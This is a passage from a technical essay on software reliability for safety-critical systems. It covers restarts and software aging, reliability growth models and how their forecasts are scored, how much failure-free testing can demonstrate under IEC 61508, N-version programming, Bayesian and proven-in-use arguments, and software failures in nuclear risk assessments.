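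Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez (2024), in *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance*, call such methods "environmental diversity", because the program stays the same and only the conditions around it change. They describe two commercial examples, a cluster of IBM application servers and Avaya's gateway servers. These remedies cut across the division between random and systematic failure:

| Remedy | Broken transmitter | Flipped bit in memory | Race | Overflow |
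|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | No help | Works once the program rewrites the bit | Works | No help |
| Restart | No help | Works | Works | No help |
| Identical copy | Works | Works | Works, unless in lockstep | No help |

All of them require something to notice the failure, but software often fails without stopping. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop reviewed 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in spacecraft and aircraft. In 47 of them, the software produced a wrong output instead of stopping. Prokop judged that a restart would have cleared the problem in only four cases: three of the eight in which the software stopped and one of the other 47.

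These judgments are subjective, and the selection of incidents makes restarts look less effective than they are, because a failure that a restart quickly fixed would seldom become famous. Gray's evidence has the opposite bias because it covers only faults that a process detected. *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System* (Lee and Iyer, 1995), a follow-up on Tandem's operating system, likewise covers only software faults that made a processor fail and a backup take over. Neither study measures how often retrying would correct a controller that sends the wrong command without detecting a fault.

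A safety function may also have no time to restart. The tank's valve has to close within two seconds, which leaves time to check the command again after a hundredth of a second but not for a one-minute restart of the controller. Prokop's list includes the Beresheet lander, which crashed on the Moon in 2019 after restarts shut down its engine during the descent.

### Software aging and scheduled restarts

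Prokop thought a restart could have cleared only one of the wrong outputs, which came from an aging-related bug in the Patriot missile-defense system. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The system counted time in tenths of a second. A tenth has no exact binary form, so converting the count to seconds introduced an error that grew with running time and reached about a third of a second after 100 hours. A Scud travels more than 500 meters in that time, so the system looked for it in the wrong place.

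Restarting the system reset the clock and removed the error. A few days before the attack, the Patriot project office had warned users that very long running times could spoil the system's aim, but did not say how long was too long. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

Engineers call the gradual deterioration of a running program "software aging", although the code doesn't change. Often the program keeps reserving memory without releasing it, or never closes files it has opened. The usual remedy is a scheduled restart, called "rejuvenation". Like replacing a part before it wears out, this helps only if the failure rate rises with time.

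Restarting also leaves the plant briefly unprotected. Suppose the tank's controller leaks memory and would stop after about 80 days, and a restart takes one minute. Restarting it monthly while the plant keeps running adds about 0.00002 to the probability of failure on demand. Restarting it daily adds 0.0007, which is most of the SIL 3 limit. The Patriot also could not detect targets for a minute or more during each restart.

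A restart can't clear a problem that survives in storage or that the restart itself recreates. According to Prokop, the Mars rover Spirit restarted repeatedly in 2004 because its memory was full. Even when restarts work, the bug can remain for years because nobody sees a failure that would prompt them to fix it.

### Random, or hard to observe?

Better instruments can make a Mandelbug repeatable. Weiss and colleagues describe debuggers that record a program's execution and let an engineer step backward from the failure to its cause. Some processors have built-in circuits that record this without disturbing the timing, although the recording typically covers only a few seconds. With a recording of the missed surge, an engineer could replay the tank's race as reliably as the overflow. Since the program would be unchanged, the failure must have seemed random because of what the engineer couldn't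 see.

But even with a complete recording, nobody could predict when the next surge will arrive relative to the lamp, so the race still has a failure probability, like the overflow. Heisenbugs are therefore no better evidence than Bohrbugs that software itself behaves randomly.

IEC 61508's two classes are a poor guide to whether a failure will recur. A failure caused by a rare race condition is systematic under the standard, even though the next attempt will almost certainly succeed. If a resistor in a transmitter cracks, the transmitter will give the wrong reading on every attempt, but the standard classes this as a random hardware failure.

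## Models that predict reliability from bugs found during testing

When a program fails in a test, programmers usually fix the bug before testing continues. If the fixes work, failures become rarer. A software reliability growth model is a formula that an analyst fits to the times of these failures to estimate the program's current failure rate and forecast how much further testing would lower it. Researchers have proposed such models since the late 1960s. *Good enough reliability models* (2024), a post on Derek Jones's blog, mentions a 1987 textbook that discusses 18 of them.

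### Three models

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest models in 1972. It assumes that a program starts with N faults and that each causes failures at the same rate φ. Every correction removes one fault and adds none. After i corrections, the failure rate is therefore:

λ = (N − i)φ

The time to the next failure is exponentially distributed. The analyst chooses the N and φ that make the recorded failure times most probable. If the times between failures are not getting longer, the best-fitting N is infinite, meaning the corrections have had no effect.

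In Goel and Okumoto's model of 1979, the expected number of failures by time t is:

m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt))

The failure rate is the slope of this curve, ab·exp(−bt), where a is the expected initial number of faults and b is the rate at which each fault causes failures. Abdel-Ghaly (1986) explains in *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models* that this formula follows from Jelinski and Moranda's assumptions if the initial number of faults has a Poisson distribution. Goel–Okumoto therefore also assumes that all faults contribute equally to the failure rate and that corrections are perfect.

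Littlewood and Verrall's 1973 model allows for corrections that go wrong, as when a programmer introduces a new bug. The failure rate after each correction is random. In the version that Abdel-Ghaly tested, the average rate after i corrections is α/(β₁ + β₂(i + 1)), where the analyst fits the three constants to the data. If β₂ is positive, a correction will probably lower the failure rate but may raise it. The model has no fixed number of faults, so the average rate never reaches zero.

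These assumptions lead to very different long-range forecasts. Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes the same amount of extra testing under Goel–Okumoto, but eventually requires about a hundredfold increase in total testing under Littlewood–Verrall.

All three models can predict failures in service only if the tests follow the operational profile, the mix of inputs in real use. *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025), another post on Jones's blog, notes that managers probably care more about finding as many faults as possible than about imitating customer use.

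### A forecast of one failure in a billion hours

Suppose an analyst fits the Goel–Okumoto model to a program's failures and gets a = 100 faults and b = 0.01 per hour. The predicted failure rate starts at one per hour, then falls to 10⁻⁴ per hour after about 920 hours of testing and to 10⁻⁹ after about 2,070. Under this model, about twelve weeks of continuous testing would meet the aircraft target for catastrophic failures.

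In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield showed that a program that started with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most N/(eT) after T hours of testing. Bishop later applied this worst-case limit to safety integrity levels.

| Hours of testing | Faults remaining (Goel–Okumoto) | Failures per hour (Goel–Okumoto) | Failures per hour (worst-case limit for 100 faults) |
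|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 920 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| 2,070 | 0.0000001 | 0.000000001 | 0.018 |

After 2,070 hours, the limit guarantees only a failure rate of at most about one every 56 hours, 18 million times the predicted rate. To guarantee a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test would have to last about four million years.

The gap comes from the methods' different assumptions about how often each fault causes a failure. Goel–Okumoto gives all 100 faults the same rate of 0.01 per hour, so after 2,070 hours there is one chance in ten million that any remain. The worst-case limit allows any rates, and its worst case is 100 faults that each cause a failure about once in 2,070 hours. That case is too pessimistic here, because a program with those faults would have started with one failure every 21 hours, not one every hour.

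A much smaller change is enough to make the forecast badly wrong. Suppose that 99 of the faults have a rate of 0.01 per hour and the last one causes a failure once in 2,070 hours on average. The early failures would look the same, so the analyst would fit almost the same curve. But the last fault has a 37% chance of going undetected in the test, which makes the expected failure rate about 0.00018 per hour, or 180,000 times the prediction. The testers would most likely see no failures between 920 and 2,070 hours, so the further 100,000-fold improvement that Goel–Okumoto predicts for that period comes from the formula rather than from anything they observe.

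Bishop and Bloomfield also calculate that if the faults' rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, the true failure rate is only about a quarter of the limit. For the 100 faults, that would be about 0.004 per hour after 2,070 hours, still far above the Goel–Okumoto figure. Bishop and Bloomfield later derive a less pessimistic limit in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, based on evidence that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

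The limit assumes that use is stable and that each fault is corrected the first time it causes a failure. If programmers need d failures to diagnose each fault, the limit is d times higher. A faulty correction can also violate the limit for a while, but the effect fades if testing continues long enough.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with records from an experiment, two software projects and a telephone switch. Most of the experiment's results were within the limit. In the other records, the observed time between failures was sometimes shorter than the limit allows, probably because the pattern of use had changed, but the long-term trends agreed with the limit reasonably well. For the telephone switch, the limit was sometimes too pessimistic by more than a factor of ten.

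These comparisons make the method look better than a real forecast would, because the number of faults, N, came from hindsight. For the experiment, Bishop and Bloomfield used the 31 faults that testing had found, and for the other records they used about 1.5 times the number of known faults. A developer has to estimate N before the faults appear. One possible source is the IEEE's recommended practice on software reliability (2008), which includes a chart that projects the density of design defects from the capability of the developer's organization.

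### Faults that almost never cause a failure

The best-known evidence that some faults cause failures more often than others comes from E. N. Adams of IBM, who in 1984 analyzed how often individual defects caused problems for users of the company's software. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. The data are unusual because they include how much customers used the software. IBM had these figures because it charged by machine usage, according to Derek Jones in the same 2020 mailing-list discussion as Ladkin.

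If 33 of the 100 faults in the example were this rare, together they would cause about 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, or 750 times the Goel–Okumoto forecast. A test of 2,070 hours would have less than a 0.2% chance of revealing any of them.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit of maintenance came from correcting a few frequent defects early in a product's life. Later corrections prevented few failures and could introduce new bugs, so the typical user of an older product did better to correct a defect only after it caused trouble.

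Rare faults also explain why testing brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. By the 130th failure, the total testing time was 70 times that estimate. They blame the shortage of information in failure records, which a better formula cannot fix.

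Abdel-Ghaly's results for the Jelinski–Moranda model show how unequal faults mislead an analyst. The data set, System 1, contains 136 intervals between failures, measured in seconds of execution, that the engineer John Musa had collected.

| Failures so far | Estimated faults at the start | Estimated faults remaining | Estimated failures per second from each fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55 | 15 | 0.000199 |
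| 60 | 77 | 17 | 0.000118 |
| 80 | 99 | 19 | 0.000079 |
| 100 | 106 | 6 | 0.000067 |
| 120 | 133 | 13 | 0.000040 |
| 130 | 138 | 8 | 0.000037 |

After 40 failures, the model estimated that 15 faults remained, but 96 more failures followed. The estimated failure rate per fault should have stayed the same, but it fell by a factor of five. The faults that caused failures most often had appeared first, and the model assumed that the remaining faults were few and caused failures just as often.

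### Scoring the forecasts

Abdel-Ghaly tested ten models on 18 sets of times between failures, and related versions on 11 sets of failure counts. For each set, he fitted a model to the early failures, forecast the time to the next one and compared the forecast with the actual time. He then added that failure to the data and repeated the process.

Each forecast is a probability distribution, so a single result cannot show that it was wrong. Abdel-Ghaly therefore scored each forecast by the probability it had given to a failure by the time one occurred. For example, if the model gave a 30% chance of failure within an hour and the program failed after exactly an hour, the score is 0.3. A well-calibrated model produces scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many low scores mean that failures came sooner than predicted. The u-plot is a graph of these scores, and its largest distance from a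 diagonal line measures the bias. A related graph, the y-plot, shows whether the errors change over time.

A useless model can pass both tests. D. R. Miller deliberately proposed one that predicts the next time between failures from only the last one or two. Its errors average out, so both of its graphs for System 1 look good. To expose such models, Abdel-Ghaly multiplied the probability densities that each model had assigned to the actual failure times. This product, the prequential likelihood, is lower when forecasts are erratic or biased. By the 135th failure, the product for Littlewood–Verrall was nearly 400 billion times the product for Miller's model.

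On the same score, the leading model can change within a single project. Jelinski–Moranda led Littlewood–Verrall by 6.5 to one after 95 failures, but Littlewood–Verrall led by more than 800 to one after 135.

The direction of a model's errors can also change from one project to the next:

| Data | Failures | Jelinski–Moranda | Goel–Okumoto | Littlewood–Verrall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 136 | Too optimistic | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic |
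| System B10 | 86 | No significant bias | Too pessimistic | Somewhat too pessimistic |
| British Aerospace system | 207 | Good | Good | Good |

No model was best on every data set. Jelinski–Moranda and its relatives, including Goel–Okumoto, did worse than other models on most sets, which Abdel-Ghaly attributes to their assumption that all faults contribute equally to the failure rate. In *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986) recommend that users choose a model by its record on their own program. This is sensible for predicting the next failure, but Abdel-Ghaly warns in the thesis that the methods are not useful for predicting how long a program needs to reach a target reliability. The figure of 2,070 hours is a prediction of this second kind.

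### Recalibration

If a model's errors are consistent, an analyst can correct them. Suppose a model has repeatedly given a 30% chance of failure by a certain time, and failure occurred by then in half of those forecasts. The analyst then replaces 30% with 50% in the next forecast and corrects other percentages the same way. Littlewood and colleagues developed this method, called recalibration, in the 1980s. In a 2025 mailing-list exchange, *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, Littlewood describes it as letting a model learn from its past errors.

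The Littlewood–Verrall model's forecasts for System 1 were consistently too pessimistic, which makes the model a good candidate for recalibration. Recalibration works less well when a model's errors change over time, and it needs many past forecasts. According to a reply in the same exchange, nobody has validated the method on large enough data sets, and it is "an idea in waiting". Recalibration also can't correct a forecast of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, because there are no earlier results at that level to compare with the forecasts.

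### Later comparisons

No model has consistently predicted best in later tests either. Across fifty data sets, Goel–Okumoto was among the best predictors for industrial projects, but Gompertz and Yamada did best on open-source software. In a separate comparison of nine models, the exponential curve used by Goel–Okumoto best predicted the defects left in a company's releases, but the analysts had to adjust the data or the method for each release.

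Goel–Okumoto's good results here are consistent with its poor results in Abdel-Ghaly's thesis, because counting defects is easier than predicting a failure rate. In the example with 99 frequent faults and one rare one, an analyst who predicts 99 faults is off by only 1%, but the rare fault causes almost all of the failures after 2,070 hours.

*Good enough reliability models* concludes that there is too little data to be confident that any model consistently predicts better than the others. Nearly all the data behind the models comes from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s, and researchers still tend to fit slightly modified formulas to a few tiny data sets. The 2025 post concludes that there is not yet anything better than a worst-case model for estimating the chance of a failure in one hour of operation. It also reports that the Jelinski–Moranda model does not match the available data.

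Littlewood and Strigini were more positive than Jones, writing in 1993 that accurate predictions were possible in many cases. The views differ partly because Littlewood and Strigini choose a model by its record on one program and use it for modest reliability levels, whereas Jones is looking for a general model that works across programs.

Researchers have also trained neural networks on failure records since the early 1990s. A network can fit more kinds of curve than a fixed formula, which might help with short-term forecasts, but it needs more data. The System 1 record has only 136 failures, and most of the public records are decades old. Failure records also contain no direct information about a rare fault that has not yet caused a failure, whichever method is used.

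### Where engineers use the models

The models are most useful for deciding whether more testing is worth its cost. If the next ten failures are likely to take a month to find, a manager can compare the cost of that month with the benefit of ten corrections. For this purpose, the forecast only has to be roughly right about the near future. The test does not have to imitate real use, because the forecast is about failures found during testing.

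Some users have applied the models to critical software. *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software* (Schneidewind, 1997) combines reliability predictions with risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing the Space Shuttle's flight software. The Pentagon's test office has posted the IEEE's recommended practice on its website, which suggests some interest in the models in the defense sector.

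DO-178C gives no guidance on software reliability models because its committee did not consider the results of the available methods trustworthy enough. Much of this caution is explained by the amount of testing the models require. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, estimate that demonstrating a given mean time between failures with a reliability growth model can take several hundred times that many hours of testing. For a mean time of 1,000 hours, a hundred test machines could finish in a few months. For the billion hours that regulators associate with catastrophic aircraft failures, the test would need several hundred billion hours.

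Growth models also assume that the latest correction worked, or at least that corrections work on average. The latest correction to a safety system may have introduced a worse fault than the one it removed. The British nuclear industry therefore treats any changed program as new and requires its reliability to be demonstrated from scratch.

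## How much reliability failure-free testing can show

To demonstrate a program's reliability from scratch, testers run the finished version on demands chosen at random from its operational profile. They correct nothing while the test lasts. If the demands form a Bernoulli process, a program that fails on each demand with probability p handles n demands without a failure with probability:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np)

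The tank's controller mishandles one pressure surge in fifty, so its chance of passing falls to 5% after about 150 surges. If a controller does pass, it is unlikely to have a fault of that size. For any other limit p, setting exp(−np) equal to 0.05 gives the length of the test:

n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

So 3/p demands without a failure support a failure probability below p with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the test needs about 4.6/p demands, because −ln(0.01) is about 4.6. The rule also works for continuous operation, with hours in place of demands and a failure rate per hour in place of p. The 27 FIT for the memory chips came from the same formula at 60% confidence.

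A program has to be much better than the limit for its developer to be fairly sure it will pass. Even a program with a tenth of the permitted failure probability has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3/p demands. The test also has to be longer if failures cluster. In Salako and Zhao's example, where failures come in runs that average ten, 95% confidence requires about 30/p demands.

### The table in Annex D

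Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, applies this rule to the upper limit of each SIL. Annex D of IEC 61508-7, the standard's volume of techniques, has its own table, which Daniels and Tudor reprint. The annex is guidance, not a requirement. At 95% confidence, the two compare as follows:

| Level | Failure-free demands, Ladkin | Failure-free demands, Annex D | Failure-free hours, Ladkin | Failure-free hours, Annex D |
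|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 30 million | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 300 million | 3 billion |

The figures in Annex D are ten times as high because they match the strict end of each band. For SIL 2, 3,000 demands show a failure probability below 0.001, but the level only requires it to be below 0.01. The extra factor of ten is useful because it leaves nine-tenths of the limit for the hardware. In the earlier SIL 2 example, the hardware left only 0.004 for the software, so 750 demands would be enough.

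One entry in the reprinted table can't be right. For SIL 1 in continuous operation, it gives 3 million hours for 95% confidence but only 460,000 for 99%, which would mean that higher confidence takes less testing. The other rows imply that the 99% figure should be 4.6 million. With 460,000 failure-free hours, an engineer could claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour with only 37% confidence. The error may be in the standard or in the reprint.

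In their 2022 letter, Littlewood and Strigini make a different criticism, that the table gives two-sided confidence intervals when a user only wants to know that p is below some bound. They are right about what the user wants, but the table's factors of 3 and 4.6 are already the one-sided values. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so it would require −ln(0.025)/p, or 3.7/p, demands, and a two-sided 99% interval would require 5.3/p.

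### Targets beyond the reach of testing

To show with 95% confidence that a system meets the aircraft target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, testers would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. The target is not too strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even if it is met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

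Testers can shorten a test by running many copies of a system at once. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Computing is far cheaper now, but each copy still needs a realistic simulation of the aircraft and some way to check its answers.

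Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli kept the same target and assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second:

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.1 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A flight-control system reads its inputs at least ten times a second, so it belongs in the top row. The tank's shutdown function is easier to test because surges can be simulated quickly. If dangerous surges come once in ten years, the plant would take 300,000 years to produce the 30,000 surges needed for SIL 4, but a simulator that produces one surge a minute could do so in 21 days.

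Butler and Finelli also tried to shorten the test by fitting a reliability growth model to the failure records of six experimental programs and extrapolating to the aircraft target. Even if the model stayed accurate that far, finding just the last bug needed to reach that target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

### Several versions of one program

N-version programming adds redundancy to software by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter take the majority answer. Butler and Finelli explain that this is attractive because testers could check each version separately instead of testing the complete system to its much lower target failure rate. If three versions each fail on one run in a million, independently, at least two fail together on about three runs in a trillion. At one run per second, the system would fail about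 once in 100 million hours, but testers could check each version's failure rate in about five weeks.

This depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests.

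The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only zero. About half of the faults appeared in at least two programs, and the common faults found in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities.

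Most of the students had less than a year's programming experience outside their degrees, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson say they do not know whether the result extends to other programs, but Butler and Finelli say other experiments confirmed it.

Versions can fail together even if their programmers share no habits, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, and that each version independently fails on a tenth of these and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, a given pair would fail together on one input in a million. The pair actually fails together on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

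An engineer could try to measure this dependence and allow for it, but would face the original problem again. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. The testers might then assume that the versions fail independently and claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

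Using several versions can still make a system safer. Daniels and Tudor cite Les Hatton's 1997 analysis of the Knight and Leveson data, in which a majority vote among three versions failed five to nine times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed several hundred times less often. A fivefold improvement would still not make it possible to verify a target of 10⁻⁹ by testing.

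Cost used to be another obstacle. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. Voting among more versions is now affordable, but the lower cost doesn't make them independent. Programs from one model could easily share more mistakes than programs from 27 students.

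### Evidence from before the test

Littlewood and Strigini prefer Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. They calculate in their 1993 paper that an assessor who starts with no view and sees t hours without a failure should give even odds on another t hours without one. By this calculation, 10,000 failure-free hours give only a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will also be failure-free, whereas Daniels and Tudor write that they would give "a high degree of confidence".

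A stronger prior gives a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion may then depend more on the prior than on the test. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and ask what an assessor must have believed beforehand to give it a 50% chance of lasting another million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor must already have put that chance at 46%, so the test added only four percentage points.

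Few assessors could justify a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs and assumes the worst case consistent with them. Littlewood and Strigini recommend several papers on such arguments, including one from 2011 by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) continues this line of work.

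One useful belief is the probability that a program is fault-free, which Rushby and colleagues wanted to estimate for aircraft software. Littlewood introduced this idea of a "possibly perfect" program in 1998. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the tank's controller is fault-free, and it then handles 1,000 random surges correctly. If a faulty controller would fail with probability p on each surge, the chance of failure on the next one is:

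P = 0.1 × p × exp(−1000p) / [0.9 + 0.1 × exp(−1000p)]

The numerator is the chance that the controller is faulty, passes the test and then fails. The denominator is the chance that it passes at all. Nobody knows p, so the assessor uses the value that makes P largest, as in Bishop's limit on failure rates. That value is about 0.001, which gives P = 0.00004. An assessor who considered every value of p equally likely would get P = 0.001, about 25 times as much.

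The result depends heavily on the initial belief. The following table gives the worst case after the same 1,000 surges:

| Initial belief that the program is fault-free | Chance of failure on the next demand | At least one failure in the next 1,000 demands | At least one failure in the next 100,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00028 | 17% | 48% |
| 90% | 0.00004 | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.000004 | 0.25% | 0.95% |

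Judged by the chance of failure on the next demand, the three beliefs correspond to SIL 3, SIL 4 and something better than SIL 4. The objection that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior is strongest over the next 100,000 demands. The chance of failure there is almost as high as the assessor's original doubt, because a fault rare enough to pass the test could still cause a failure over that many demands. The test makes more difference over the next 1,000 demands, where it reduces a 10% doubt to a 2.6% chance of failure.

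The initial 90% also needs evidence, such as the record of earlier programs from the same development process. If an assessor starts with no view and n earlier programs have all succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. Eight successes would justify 90%, but 99% would require 98 successes. Few developers have written 98 similar programs, and it is hard to establish that even one of them was fault-free.

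A possibly perfect program is more useful as a backup. Suppose one channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and a simpler second channel has a 99% chance of being fault-free. Both can fail on a demand only if the first channel fails and the second is faulty. Whether the second channel contains a fault does not depend on which demand arrives, so the engineer can multiply 0.001 by the 0.01 chance of a fault. The chance that both fail is therefore at most 0.00001, even if a faulty second channel would fail on all the same demands as the first. Difficult inputs therefore don't undermine this argument as they do the one for N-version programming, but someone still has to justify the 99%, perhaps with a formal proof.

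### Claims from past use

Years of service can replace a test if the same statistical conditions hold. Engineers call software accepted on this basis "proven in use". Ladkin describes a company whose industrial sensors have not had a software failure in decades. The company wrote the software before IEC 61508 existed, so it did not follow the standard's process. A strict reading of the standard would require the company to rewrite the software for new safety applications, and the new program would have no service record.

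Suppose 10,000 of these sensors have each run for 20 years. Those 1.75 billion hours would support a software failure rate below 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence, which is within SIL 4. But this assumes the company hears about every failure. If customers report only one in ten, the limit rises to 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, which is SIL 3. Ladkin's 2015 paper also warns that one failure can mask another, so even a careful record may be incomplete.

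In the same paper, Ladkin is much more skeptical about operating systems. A client wants to run a SIL 3 function on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, which is more than three times the amount in Ladkin's table but only a third of that in Annex D. An operating system's behavior depends on earlier inputs, so Ladkin treats everything between start-up and shutdown as a single input. Such a long sequence almost never occurs twice. Ladkin concludes that the client would have to show that exactly the recorded sequences will occur again, which seems impossible.

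That condition is too strict, because the client's future sequences only have to come from the same probability distribution as the recorded ones. If the system restarts once a month, the logs contain about 137,000 complete runs. At 95% confidence, they support a failure probability below 0.000022 per run, or 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within SIL 3. The hard part is showing that a new application will use the operating system in the same way as the old ones, for the same length of time between restarts. Annex D nevertheless calls its approach "particularly appropriate" for qualifying operating systems.

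A 2022 mailing-list message, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, reports almost universal agreement among specialists that the annex is not detailed enough, but much disagreement about what to add. Its writer had set up a German committee on the subject in 2016, but the committee broke up. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, the third edition revises the annex with new wording, explanations and examples on proven-in-use claims. Voting on that edition closed on 13 November 2026.

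### After a change

A record of failure-free operation applies only to the version of the program that produced it, running on the same hardware. Testers must restart the count after correcting a fault, because the correction may have added a worse one. A failure alone does not require a restart. If the program stays the same, one failure during the test raises the number of demands needed for 95% confidence from 3.0/p to 4.7/p. Daniels and Tudor, however, say that testers must start again after any failure, and after any change unless they can justify keeping the earlier data.

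Conservative Bayesian inference can let an assessor use part of the old record after a program changes. Suppose the tank's controller has handled 3,000 surges and programmers then change one function. The old record still limits the chance of failure from any faults that the change did not affect. If the assessor is 95% sure that the change added no new fault, another 100 surges without a failure limit the chance that a new fault causes a failure on the next surge to about 0.0002. For a completely unknown program, the chance of failure on the next surge would be about 0.01 after 100 surges without a failure. The assessor needs a reason for the 95%, such as an analysis showing that the change cannot affect the rest of the program.

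After a complete rewrite, an assessor can apply much less of the earlier evidence to the new software. If the sensor company rewrote its software to comply with IEC 61508, all 1.75 billion hours of operation would come from the old version. Even if customers reported every failure, 10,000 sensors with the new software would have to run without failure for 3.4 years to support SIL 4 again.

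## Putting digital failures into nuclear risk assessments

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a nuclear plant estimates how often an accident would damage the reactor core. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a loss of the main water supply to the boilers, and the safety functions that would then have to work. They use fault trees to calculate each function's probability of failure. For every combination of failures that leads to core damage, they multiply the frequency of the starting event by the probabilities of those failures, then add up the results.

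Every failure in this calculation needs a probability. Leaving out the software in a shutdown system has the same effect as assuming it can never fail. IEC 61508 can omit a software failure rate because it instead sets requirements for how rigorously the software is developed, but an analyst can't enter those requirements into a fault tree.

Regulators also use the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has encouraged PRA in all its regulatory work since 1995, as far as methods and data allow. STUK, the Finnish nuclear safety authority, cites a national requirement that reactor shutdown fail on fewer than one demand in 100,000 "with a good confidence". The role of PRA is growing in all 22 countries that responded to a survey summarized in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)* (Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith, 2026).

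### One program in four channels

Suppose a reactor has four protection channels, each with its own sensors and computer, and shuts down when any two call for it. Each channel's hardware has an average probability of failure on demand of 0.001, with a beta factor of 2%. All four computers run the same program, which gives the wrong answer on one demand in 10,000. The reactor gets no shutdown signal if any of these events occurs:

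| Event | Probability per demand |
|---|---|
| Hardware in at least three channels fails independently | 0.000000008 |
| A shared cause disables the hardware in all four channels | 0.00002 |
| The program gives the wrong answer in all four channels | 0.0001 |
| No shutdown signal | 0.00012 |

Without software failures, the total would be 0.00002, six times lower. A fifth channel running the same program would barely change it, and perfect hardware would lower it by a sixth. A separately designed backup that fails independently on one demand in 1,000 would make it 1,000 times lower. The result therefore depends mostly on the software's failure probability and on whether anything else can shut the reactor down.

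### Methods for estimating the software's failure probability

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned value | Expert judgment or a customary figure | One probability |
| Statistical testing | The system's responses to simulated plant demands | A probability distribution or an upper limit |
| Bayesian belief network | Ratings of the development work, and the program's size | An estimate of the remaining faults, converted to a failure probability |
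| Context-based model | The plant conditions in each accident sequence | A separate probability for each sequence |

Data on software failures are very limited, so analysts typically assign a value for the probability of failure, according to *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023). Some methods combine several kinds of evidence. For example, *Quantification of reactor protection system software reliability* (Bäckström, Holmberg and colleagues, 2014) uses both direct and indirect evidence to estimate the failure probability of one software module.

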